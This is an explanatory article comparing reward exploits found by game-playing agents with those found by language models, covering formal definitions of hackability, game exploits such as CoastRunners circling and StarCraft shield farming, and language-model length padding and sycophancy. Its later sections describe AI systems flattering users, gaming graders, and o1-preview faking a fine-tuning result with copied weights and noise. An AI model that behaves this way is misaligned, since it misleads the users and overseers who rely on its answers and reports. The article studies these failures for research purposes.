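# How reward exploits found by game agents differ from those found by language models

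## What counts as a reward exploit

A reward exploit is behaviour that earns a high reward but fails the purpose the reward was meant to serve. For example, an agent trained to play a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race. Similarly, a chatbot trained on people's ratings can learn to praise a user's bad plan because raters tend to like praise. Researchers also call such behaviour reward hacking or specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the latter in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome".

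### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, for what it does. It picks each action using its policy, which gives every available action a probability in each situation. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single race, and its return is the sum of its rewards. During training, the agent plays many episodes, and its policy shifts towards the actions that led to high returns. The agent also needs exploration, which usually means choosing some actions at random, because it learns nothing about actions it never tries.

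*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising results in machine learning, gives the example of a home robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. The robot optimizes only that reward, not the owner's wish for a tidy kitchen.

Language models fit the same scheme. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next word or piece of a word, and an episode is one answer. The model explores by sampling its words at random according to their probabilities, so one prompt yields many different answers. The reward often arrives only once, when the answer is complete.

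The proxy reward is the score computed in training. It stands in for the intended objective, which is what the designers wanted, whether or not anything measures it. Designers have good reasons not to reward the objective directly. According to Dharna and colleagues' collection, a program can easily detect a win in the dungeon game NetHack, but wins are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning would have no signal to learn from. Other objectives, such as a suitably polite tone of conversation, have no formula that could be used as a reward.

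### Where the reward comes from

A game agent's reward usually comes from a few lines of code that read the game's score counter or, in a simulator, compute a formula from the state of the simulated world. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a traffic simulator in which the proxy reward is the average speed of the vehicles and the true reward is a short total commute.

No counter records the quality of an essay, so a language model needs a grader that examines its text. The grader may be a person, a reward model (a network trained on human comparisons to score answers numerically), an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade another model's answer), or a test, such as a program that runs submitted code or compares a final number with the known solution. All of these graders lose information, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Reward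 Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. A test is exact about what it checks, but if it checks only the final number, a lucky guess gets the same mark as a sound derivation.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next they show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person prefers, and train a reward model to predict those choices. The usual formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

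$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

An answer that scores one point above its rival should therefore win about 73% of comparisons. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers commonly subtract a KL penalty from the score to limit how far the model's outputs move from the starting model's distribution. People no longer judge the answers at this stage. The reward model's score is a proxy for a person's choice, which is itself a proxy for quality.

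*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that works with any grader. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the grader scores each one. Training then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly the update makes that answer more or less probable. If the grader accepts one answer in a group of eight (reward 1) and rejects the other seven (reward 0), the accepted answer has an advantage of about 2.5 and each rejected one about −0.35. If the grader accepts six of the eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of only 0.54.

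This arithmetic does not depend on whether the accepted answer is right. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, trained a small model by GRPO on mathematics problems with an LLM judge as the only reward. One of their judges accepted a lone "{" as a correct solution on 63% of the problems they tried, and an accepted "{" earns the same advantage as a real solution. To tell the two apart, they used a hidden check, which is a measure of true performance that gives no reward and is never shown to the policy. Their check was a program that compares the final answer with the reference, and it agreed with a blind audit by hand on 195 of 200 answers. Without a hidden check, a rising reward curve looks the same whether the model is getting better at mathematics or at exploiting the judge.

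### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write *J*(π) for the average return of a policy π under some reward function. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

$$J_{proxy}(\pi') > J_{proxy}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{true}(\pi') < J_{true}(\pi)$$

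In words, some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. Both inequalities are strict, so ties do not count. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable. Some invented numbers for a boat race:

| Policy | Proxy: points | Proxy: points capped at 100 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift near the start | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Finish the race | 100 | 100 | 10 |
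| Circle for targets | 120 | 100 | 1 |

With uncapped points, going from drifting to racing raises both the proxy and the true reward. Going from racing to circling raises the points from 100 to 120 but cuts the true reward from 10 to 1, so this pair of rewards is hackable. Removing the bottom row would make the same two rewards unhackable, because whether a pair is hackable depends on the set of policies.

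Now let the designer cap the points at 100. Circling ties with racing, no strict reversal is left, and the pair is unhackable, even though the proxy no longer separates a finished race from an endless loop. Skalse and colleagues prove that for a finite set of policies an unhackable proxy always exists that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original theorem left out. It concerns how often each policy takes each action in each state: written as points in space, these counts must not all lie on one line.)

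The cap no longer prevents hacking if policies can be random. Suppose a fourth policy tosses a coin before each episode, then races on heads and drifts on tails. It averages 55 capped points and a true reward of 5. Switching from this policy to circling raises the proxy to 100 but lowers the true reward to 1, so the pair is hackable again. The same is true for any probability of racing above 10% and below 100%.

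Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. The theorem also covers policies that cannot remember the outcome of a coin toss. For these, the proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy does not loosen the condition.

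Even in small cases, it is hard to tell by inspection whether a proxy reward is hackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that should clean three rooms of equal value. A proxy that gives reward only for cleaning the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that gives reward only for the attic is hackable, because a clean attic then scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

The theorem concerns the policies that exist and assumes nothing about which of them training will reach, so it doesn't predict whether an agent will hack its reward. Hackability is, in the paper's words, "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition is also symmetric, so it counts harmless cases, such as a dishwashing agent that would solve climate change while leaving the plates dirty. It doesn't consider the size of the loss either, so a fall in true reward from 10 to 9.99 makes a pair of reward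 functions hackable, just as a fall from 10 to 1 does.

Laidlaw and colleagues find this too strict to be useful and define hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Average speed qualifies because, among ordinary drivers, faster traffic goes with shorter commutes. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition solves most of the problem, but if the base policy drifts near the start line, the circling boat in the table doesn't count as hacking, because its true reward of 1 is higher than the base policy's 0. Skalse's definition is better for judging whether a proxy could mislead training, and Laidlaw's for judging whether training on it lowered the true reward.

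### Environment exploits and evaluator exploits

An environment exploit uses a flaw in the world, rules or code in which the agent acts. An evaluator exploit leads the grader to misjudge the work. A rough test is whether the grader was wrong about what happened. In the boat race, the score counter correctly recorded the targets the boat hit, but the game kept replacing them, so this was an environment exploit. Flattery that a rater mistakes for good advice is an evaluator exploit.

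The boundary is not sharp. Dharna and colleagues draw a similar one, between flawed rewards and environments with too few constraints, and call it fuzzy because the reward and the environment jointly specify a task. For example, a model that rewrites the tests for its own code has both tampered with its environment and obtained a false verdict on its work. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever one policy looks better than another in a faulty simulator but is worse in reality, one can construct a pair of reward functions that is hackable for the same two policies in the real world. The converse does not hold. The distinction is therefore mostly practical, but it is worth keeping because it identifies where to make the repair, such as in the simulator's code or in the instructions to the raters. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models,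 warns against pooling exploits of learned rewards, test suites and execution environments into a single rate.

Both game agents and language models can exploit either the environment or the evaluator. The best-known evaluator exploit by a game agent involved a simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp a ball. Its reward came from people who compared short video clips, much as in RLHF. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it seemed to be grasping it. The researchers dealt with this by adding visual cues that let the raters judge depth.

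In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted a set of small grid games, originally built to test game agents, into text. In one game, about watering tomatoes, a square makes every tomato look watered to the agent. The reward counts the tomatoes that look watered, while a hidden score counts those that actually are. GPT-5-mini, with no training on the game and no description of its goal, averaged 13.3 on the reward and 3.4 on the hidden score, which is consistent with the model exploiting that square.

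Çağatan and Zhao's boat race is a weaker example, although they present it as reward hacking. GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off a single scoring tile and earned 9.4 points, while a Qwen model that drove proper laps earned 24.1. Because the loop scored worse than honest play, it is a different kind of failure. When they later trained smaller models directly on the rewards of such games, the observed reward rose while the hidden score stayed flat or fell.

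### Wrong goals and cheating at deployment

Two other failures often go by the same name. One is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. Wang and colleagues list it among the "synonymous or closely related concepts". In the platform game CoinRun, the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin, which in training always lies at the far right of the level. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the trained agent competently dodged enemies but ran past the coin to the right-hand wall. The agent had earned its reward in training by doing what the designers wanted, and it earned little once it stopped doing so. It never earned a high reward while failing at the intended task, so this was not an exploit, and no change to the reward would have helped. Placing the coin at random in some of the training levels did help.

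The other kind of reward exploit is cheating at deployment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing its behaviour. After several failed attempts, the model had the script copy the reference model and add random noise to the weights to simulate the result of fine-tuning. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an essay on terminology, calls this behaviour "task gaming" and distinguishes it from exploiting a misspecified training reward. An observer cannot tell which of the two has occurred without knowing what reward the model received in training and whether that reward encouraged this kind of behaviour.

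Exploiting a training reward and cheating on a task can each occur without the other. A training reward can produce sycophancy even when there is no task to cheat on. Cheating can also appear in models whose reward never favoured it; the essay cites experiments in which training on documents about reward hacking was enough to produce it. Closing a loophole in the training environment will not remove a habit that came from somewhere else.

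In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because most measurements of cheating use finished models whose training is only partly public. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a set of multi-step tasks with tools, provides some evidence by comparing two related models. DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, and R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* treats the comparison as suggestive, which seems right, because it covers a single model family under one protocol. The result also fits a training reward that rewarded cheating about as well as one that rewarded persistence and produced cheating as a side effect.

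## Exploits of game scores and physics simulators

In the late 2010s, games were the main testing ground for reinforcement learning. They take little compute to simulate, often run faster than real time and come with a built-in score. But game designers write scores for human players, who already know that the goal of a boat race is to win. Some of the best-known reward exploits come from scores that leave such goals unstated, and others from flaws in a simulated world that its builders had not noticed.

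Many of these stories circulated only by word of mouth for years. Of the 26 anecdotes that Dharna and colleagues collected, 16 are new, including two exploits in StarCraft and one in Pokémon. The accounts are first-hand, but the StarCraft researchers were recalling experiments from about seven years earlier, so it is valuable to check their accounts against papers from the time.

### Exploits of the score

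The agent that drove its boat in circles in a lagoon was playing CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the company's researchers assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race and added the game to an internal benchmark. The lagoon held three targets that reappeared some time after each hit, and the agent timed its laps to hit all three as they came back. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the agent scored on average 20% higher than human players.

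Krakovna and colleagues trace the failure to reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal. Shaping makes learning easier, but it can change which policy is best. It is safe if it is potential-based, which means that the designer assigns every state *s* a fixed value Φ(*s*) and rewards only changes in that value:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here *s′* is the next state and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the rewards along any route add up to the value of Φ at its end minus the value at its start, so the rewards for a full circle add up to zero. If Φ measured distance along the course, a boat would lose on the way back whatever it had gained on the way out. CoastRunners gave points for every hit and never took them away, so a circling boat could keep gaining points until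 the episode ended.

OpenAI did not report fixing the agent. It suggested training on human demonstrations, since most people would try to finish the course. It also suggested adding human feedback, of which a very small amount might have been enough, or learning a "common sense" reward from many similar games.

A similar loop appeared in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players command armies in real time. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, turned the game into a benchmark of 14 small battles. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's scripted AI controls the other. The goal is to win as many battles as possible, and a battle that reaches the time limit counts as a defeat. In most battles, a reward for winning alone gives agents too little to learn from, so the default reward also rewards damaging and killing enemy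 units.

In StarCraft, units of the Protoss race have shields that absorb damage and slowly regrow when nobody attacks them. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to spare these units when they could have killed them, repeatedly letting the shields recover and then damaging them again.

Dharna and colleagues report that the designers patched the exploit, but they do not describe the patch. The patch was apparently incomplete. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested a new training algorithm on the public benchmark, and its agents mastered every battle except one, in which three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which fight at close range and have Protoss shields. After a short period of training, the agents won almost every time. Then their average return rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable.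 The paper tentatively attributes this to agents keeping the enemy alive so they could continue damaging it. Without the win rate as a separate check, the rising return would have looked like a breakthrough.

*Growing Action Spaces* (2019), which also trained agents on StarCraft battles, set its rewards so that damage could never earn more than victory. Destroying the whole enemy army earned 13 points: 1 for damage, 4 for kills and 8 for the win. A team that failed to win earned less than 5. These limits hold only if units cannot regain health. If shields regenerate, a designer could subtract points as they recover, so that each cycle of recovery and damage would add up to zero, as in potential-based shaping.

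In the role-playing game Pokémon Red, an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns any significant reward, such as a badge for beating a gym leader. To encourage exploration, Peter Whidden rewarded his agent for novelty. At each step, his program shrank an image of the game's screen and compared it with the images it had stored. If none of them was similar enough, the program rewarded the agent and stored the new image.

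The reward for new screens worked at first, and the agent soon left the room where the game starts. But once outdoors, it stayed in one part of the first town, where water, flowers and other characters moved. Their movements combined to keep producing screens that counted as new, and these were much easier to reach than the next town. Whidden found the cause by studying the area where the agent was stuck. He raised the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to earn a reward, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

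Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, because a television showing random noise would hold a novelty-seeking agent's attention indefinitely. Dharna and colleagues point out that the trap required a reward for novelty, random animation and an agent that sees raw pixels. An agent that registered only whether flowers were present would have escaped it, though it might have found another source of endless novelty.

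### Exploits of the simulator

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Each episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 40% of them, the seekers could not move and neither team scored. At each remaining step, the hiders earned 1 point if the seekers could see none of them and lost 1 point otherwise, while the seekers received the opposite score. The researchers gave no reward for using objects because they wanted to see whether competition alone would lead to tool use.

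After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters from boxes and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to push ramps up to the shelters and jump in. Ten million episodes later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building anything. The researchers thought this would be the last stage, but after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box and "surf" it to the shelter. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker that gripped the box beneath it took the box along. In response, the hiders learned to lock every box before building their shelter.

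The agents also exploited the lack of a boundary around the arena in early versions. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders picked up a wall, ran away behind it forever and always won. The technology site Packt Hub reported at the time that the hiders ran with a box, and only "in rare cases". The researchers enclosed the arena with walls and penalised agents 10 points for going too far outside an 18-metre square. The hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle to send it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at a certain angle.

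The reward did little to reveal any of this. In hide-and-seek, one team's gain is the other's loss, so a flat score can mean that both teams are improving or that neither is. Baker and colleagues therefore also tracked how far boxes and ramps moved, but box surfing increased box movement only slightly, so they had to watch the play to see what the agents were doing.

Whether box surfing is a reward exploit depends on the purpose of the game. The seekers did find the hiders, so the reward was accurate, and the paper counts surfing as the fifth of six stages of strategy. But it also lists surfing among unwanted behaviours that exploit inaccuracies in the environment. Krakovna and colleagues argue that when researchers only want to test a learning algorithm, finding a loophole is a good sign because it shows how well the algorithm optimises. It becomes a problem when researchers want the task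 done as they intended. In their view, simulator bugs reflect a false assumption about the world, which can also occur outside simulation. The designer of a real traffic system, for example, could wrongly assume that its software has no security holes.

Agents trained to play Q\*bert, an arcade game in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, found an exploit that nobody could explain. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained the agents with an evolution strategy, a method that uses only final scores, not individual actions. In each round, the program made 798 copies of a policy network and added random noise to the 1.7 million parameters of each. Each copy played one episode. The program averaged the 50 copies with the highest scores, giving more weight to the best, and used the result as the starting point for the next round.

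When the researchers watched the trained agents play, they saw two exploits. In one, instead of completing the level, the agent waited for an enemy to come close and then jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life but earned enough points for the kill to gain another, then did the same thing again. It could repeat this cycle because the researchers let an episode continue after the first lost life, so that agents could learn strategies that span several lives.

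In the other, the agent completed the first level and then hopped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game did not advance to the next level. The platforms began to blink, and the score rose to almost a million before the episode timed out. Of three training runs with this method, the best averaged 263,242 points and the next best 16,673. The researchers did not know what triggered the bug and reported no fix.

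The second StarCraft exploit was harder to notice. Jakob Foerster, one of the benchmark's creators, told Dharna and colleagues that in the first experiments without reward shaping, rewards were going up and the researchers thought the agents were learning to win skirmishes. When the researchers looked at the behaviour, they found the units were running out of the area where the agents controlled them. The software then handed the units back to StarCraft's built-in AI, which was fairly good at fighting.

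In the published benchmark, the reward without shaping is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the early experiments used the same rule, the reward was equivalent to the win rate, and the units really were winning. The win rate revealed the shield exploit in 2021, but it would not have revealed this one. The problem was that the agents weren't doing the fighting, although the benchmark was meant to train them to control the units.

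The designers changed what happened at the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over. The story rests on Foerster's recollection, but the original paper describes a related precaution. StarCraft units normally return fire automatically. Samvelyan and colleagues gave their agents copies of the units with this response switched off, to limit the influence of the game's AI.

### What game exploits have in common

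Each of these exploits depended on the details of one environment. Circling a lagoon worked in CoastRunners only because the targets reappeared, and the same policy would be useless in any other game. Small changes to an environment can also alter what agents find. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls from their arena and put one agent on each team, the agents never reached the stage of using ramps, and the hiders ran away using boxes as moving shields.

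However, the structure of an exploit can recur in other games. The exploits involving the lagoon, the shields and the baited enemy in Q\*bert are all loops in which the agent collects a reward, the game restores its source and the agent collects it again. Designers can look for such loops in a new game before training starts, although each new agent still has to discover them from scratch.

Most of the exploits look absurd to anyone watching, and it takes no expertise to see that a burning boat going round in circles is a failure. This impression comes partly from selection. Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, so an exploit that passed for normal play was less likely to enter their collection, or to be noticed by anyone. The StarCraft cases show how an exploit could pass for normal play. The winning tactic for Stalkers is to shoot, retreat and shoot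 again, so a short clip of agents farming shields could look like good play. After the handover, a viewer who had missed the first moments would have seen a competent army. Watching also fails to reveal an exploit when the viewers themselves supply the reward, as with the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp a ball.

Strange behaviour can also be legitimate. In another of the StarCraft battles, six Zealots face 24 weaker enemies, and the benchmark's designers expected agents to defend a narrow passage. In *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, one or two units instead drew most of the enemies away and died, while the others hid in a corner and later attacked from behind. The agents won by controlling their units, which is what the benchmark was for, though an observer might mistake the win for a blunder followed by a lucky escape.

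Most of the exploits earned reward reliably once agents had learned them. Whidden describes a "consistent stream of novelty rewards", and the boat beat human players on average. The Q\*bert bug is the exception, because the same network scored low in 22 of 30 test episodes that differed only in their starting conditions. But the bug yields almost a million points, so an agent that triggers it only about once in 60 attempts matches, on average, a policy that always scores 16,673.

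Another reason the evolution strategy tolerated failure is that it kept only the best 50 of its 798 copies. If the copies triggered the bug as often as the final network did, about 210 would have done so in each round, more than enough to fill all 50 places. An exploit therefore has to succeed often enough for the training method to select it, but this can be far less often than a person would call reliable.

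In hide-and-seek, the reward also depended on the opponents. Hiders can stop box surfing by locking all the boxes, but their reward kept falling even after they learned this defence. Baker and colleagues think this was probably because one or two hiders often did not have enough time to lock every box.

Small changes closed several of the exploits. Whidden adjusted one threshold, the StarCraft designers changed the rule at the boundary, and walls and a penalty kept the hiders in the arena. Such a repair requires knowing the cause, which nobody did for Q\*bert. It must also cover every situation in which the exploit works, which the shield patch apparently did not. Closing one exploit also does not prevent others. After the hiders were confined to the arena, further training produced box surfing and ramps that passed through walls.

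Some rule changes only delay the unwanted behaviour. In a variant of hide-and-seek, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and Baker and colleagues hoped to see large forts around the food. Instead, the hiders spent the preparation phase pushing the motionless seekers into a corner and walling them in with boxes. The researchers tried several versions of a penalty for hiders that came too close to the walls, which was meant to keep them near the food. Without the penalty, the trap appeared after 35 billion samples of experience. It took 70 billion when the penalty applied only after the preparation phase, and 140 billion when it applied throughout. In this last version, the hiders learned to stay near the centre and push the seekers into the corner with a long box.

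## Length padding and sycophancy

The exploits that language models learn from RLHF can work on almost any prompt because the flaw is in the grader, whereas most game exploits depend on a flaw in one environment. The two most closely studied are length padding, which is making answers longer because the grader favours length, and sycophancy, which is agreeing with users or praising them at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

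### From a mild preference to a score

Training fits a reward model's scores to people's choices through the logistic formula given earlier. If people choose answer A over answer B with probability *P*, the best-fitting gap is

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

An even split gives a score gap of zero, a 56% preference gives 0.24 points, and a 75% preference gives 1.10. Adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction, because predictions depend only on the gaps.

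Suppose raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one of the same length 75% of the time. Between two equally correct answers, they choose the one that is 100 words longer 56% of the time. The reward model then learns that correctness is worth 1.10 points and 100 extra words are worth 0.24. If it extends this pattern to longer answers, 500 extra words are worth 1.21 points. A wrong answer with 500 words of padding then scores higher than a short correct one, although no rater compared such a pair. Similarly, if 56% of raters choose the answer that takes the user's side, taking the user's side adds 0.24 points whatever the content.

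The score also doesn't show how divided the raters were. In the example, 44% of them chose the shorter of two equally correct answers, but the reward model always gives the longer one a higher score. GRPO can give a tiny gap in scores as much effect on training as a large one, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If eight answers differ only in length, their advantages are the same whether 100 extra words add 0.24 points or 0.024.

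### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the benefit of RLHF came from length. They trained language models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to open questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions on Stack Exchange, ranked by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in a dialogue, one of them when prompted to be unhelpful.

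| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before and after RLHF, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

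To measure the reward gain at equal length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length in ranges of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and compared rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain remained, but this figure is shaky because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. In another run, where a stronger KL penalty kept the answers shorter, 15% of the gain remained.

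The next experiment replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length. This reward was highest at a target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT, and fell for shorter or longer responses. The resulting models beat the starting model about as often as models trained on a learned reward did. Prompted language models judged these comparisons, and they may have favoured length themselves.

But length cannot explain all of these wins. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while answers from the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty stopped this model from padding its answers with repetition, so it learned to write more descriptive ones.

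The reward model learned to favor length more easily than whatever else had guided the raters, so its length bias was much stronger than the bias in its data. On WebGPT, it agreed with people's choices only 61.5% of the time, but its scores for different answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues followed its training and found that it scored the two answers in most pairs almost equally. It became confident mostly on pairs in which people had chosen the longer answer, and its confident mistakes were mostly in favor of the longer answer.

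Current reward models still have length biases, but several now favor shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a standard ranking. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, a small language model wrote a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). Padding does not affect whether an answer is right, so an unbiased reward model should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

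None of the five graders did. The oldest could not tell correct answers from wrong ones when both were of ordinary length, but it usually scored the correct answer higher once that answer was padded. Several newer graders more often scored a short wrong answer above the correct one when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and had apparently overcorrected. A language model trained on such a grader could raise its score by leaving out explanations that a reader needs.

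### Agreeable answers

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave a poem or an argument more positive feedback when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Even a tentative suggestion of a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27%.

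To test whether people's choices encourage sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted people's choices for 71.3% of new pairs, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. People were also more likely to choose the more truthful answer.

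They also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. In each of 266 prompts, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a plain correction in 95% of cases. The plain corrections gave no reasons, so part of this result may reflect a preference for detail. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd workers who did not hold the misconception and had no internet access to check the facts also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

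Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N selection, which samples N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score, made answers less likely to repeat a mistake in the user's question, such as the wrong author for a poem. But this kind of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2.

Newer reward models still favour agreement with users who are wrong. Fein and colleagues tested five models, each only on questions where it scored the correct option highest when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it on 24% to 63% of these questions. One of the newer models favoured the user's answer 99.6% of the time when the user was right and 58% of the time when the user was wrong. A simple correction that worked for length bias could not reduce the wrongful agreement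 without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

### When training amplifies sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the conditions under which training on a reward model makes a policy more sycophantic. For prompts in which the user holds a false belief, they divide the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

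Their analysis begins with a fixed reward. With a KL penalty, ideal training multiplies the starting probability of each answer *y* by an exponential function of its score and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_{start}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here β is the strength of optimisation. Let *p* be the share of agreeing answers under the starting policy, and let *M* be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ within each group of answers. The share of agreeing answers after training is then

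$$p' = \frac{p\,M_{agree}}{p\,M_{agree} + (1-p)\,M_{correct}}$$

Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when $M_{agree}$ is larger than $M_{correct}$. When optimisation is weak, this happens if agreeing answers score higher on average. When it is strong, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores, so a few very high-scoring answers can determine which is larger.

For example, suppose half of the starting policy's answers agree with the user and half correct the user. Every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 90% score 0 and 10% are charming enough to score 3. Corrections have the higher average score, and weak optimisation (β = 0.5) lowers the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 45%. Strong optimisation (β = 2) raises it to 85%. A developer who tested only the weakly trained model would conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy.

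How sycophantic a model becomes also depends on its starting policy. If that policy almost always corrects the user's false belief, training has few agreeing answers to amplify, so a moderately higher reward for agreement changes little.

Shapira and colleagues then ask when labellers' choices produce a reward that favours agreement. How labellers weigh agreement against correction can be measured only from pairs with one answer of each kind. For each such pair, let *P* be the probability that a labeller chooses the agreeing answer. The labeller bias is the average of $\ln(P/(1-P))$ over these pairs. If the logistic model describes labellers' choices exactly and the data are unlimited, the bias equals the average score of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting answers.

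The bias can be negative even when the agreeing answer wins most comparisons. Suppose that the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because it is dangerous. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the bias is about −0.1 because the tenth pair is lopsided enough to outweigh the other nine.

Labellers may favour answers that agree with the user because they share the user's misconception, or because agreement seems kinder even when they do not share the belief. If shared misconceptions matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it.

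They tested how often reward models favour agreement. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user's suggestion and 64 that put accuracy first. Three public reward models scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When best-of-N selection was applied to a different language model, sycophancy rose with N on these prompts and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts.

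The estimate of 30–40% has weaknesses. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so they may also have differed in tone or length, which the experiment did not control for. In at least one prompt, the user asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, so there was no false belief to correct. The selection test is more convincing because it checks a prediction about behaviour.

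The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{M_{agree}}{M_{correct}}\right)$$

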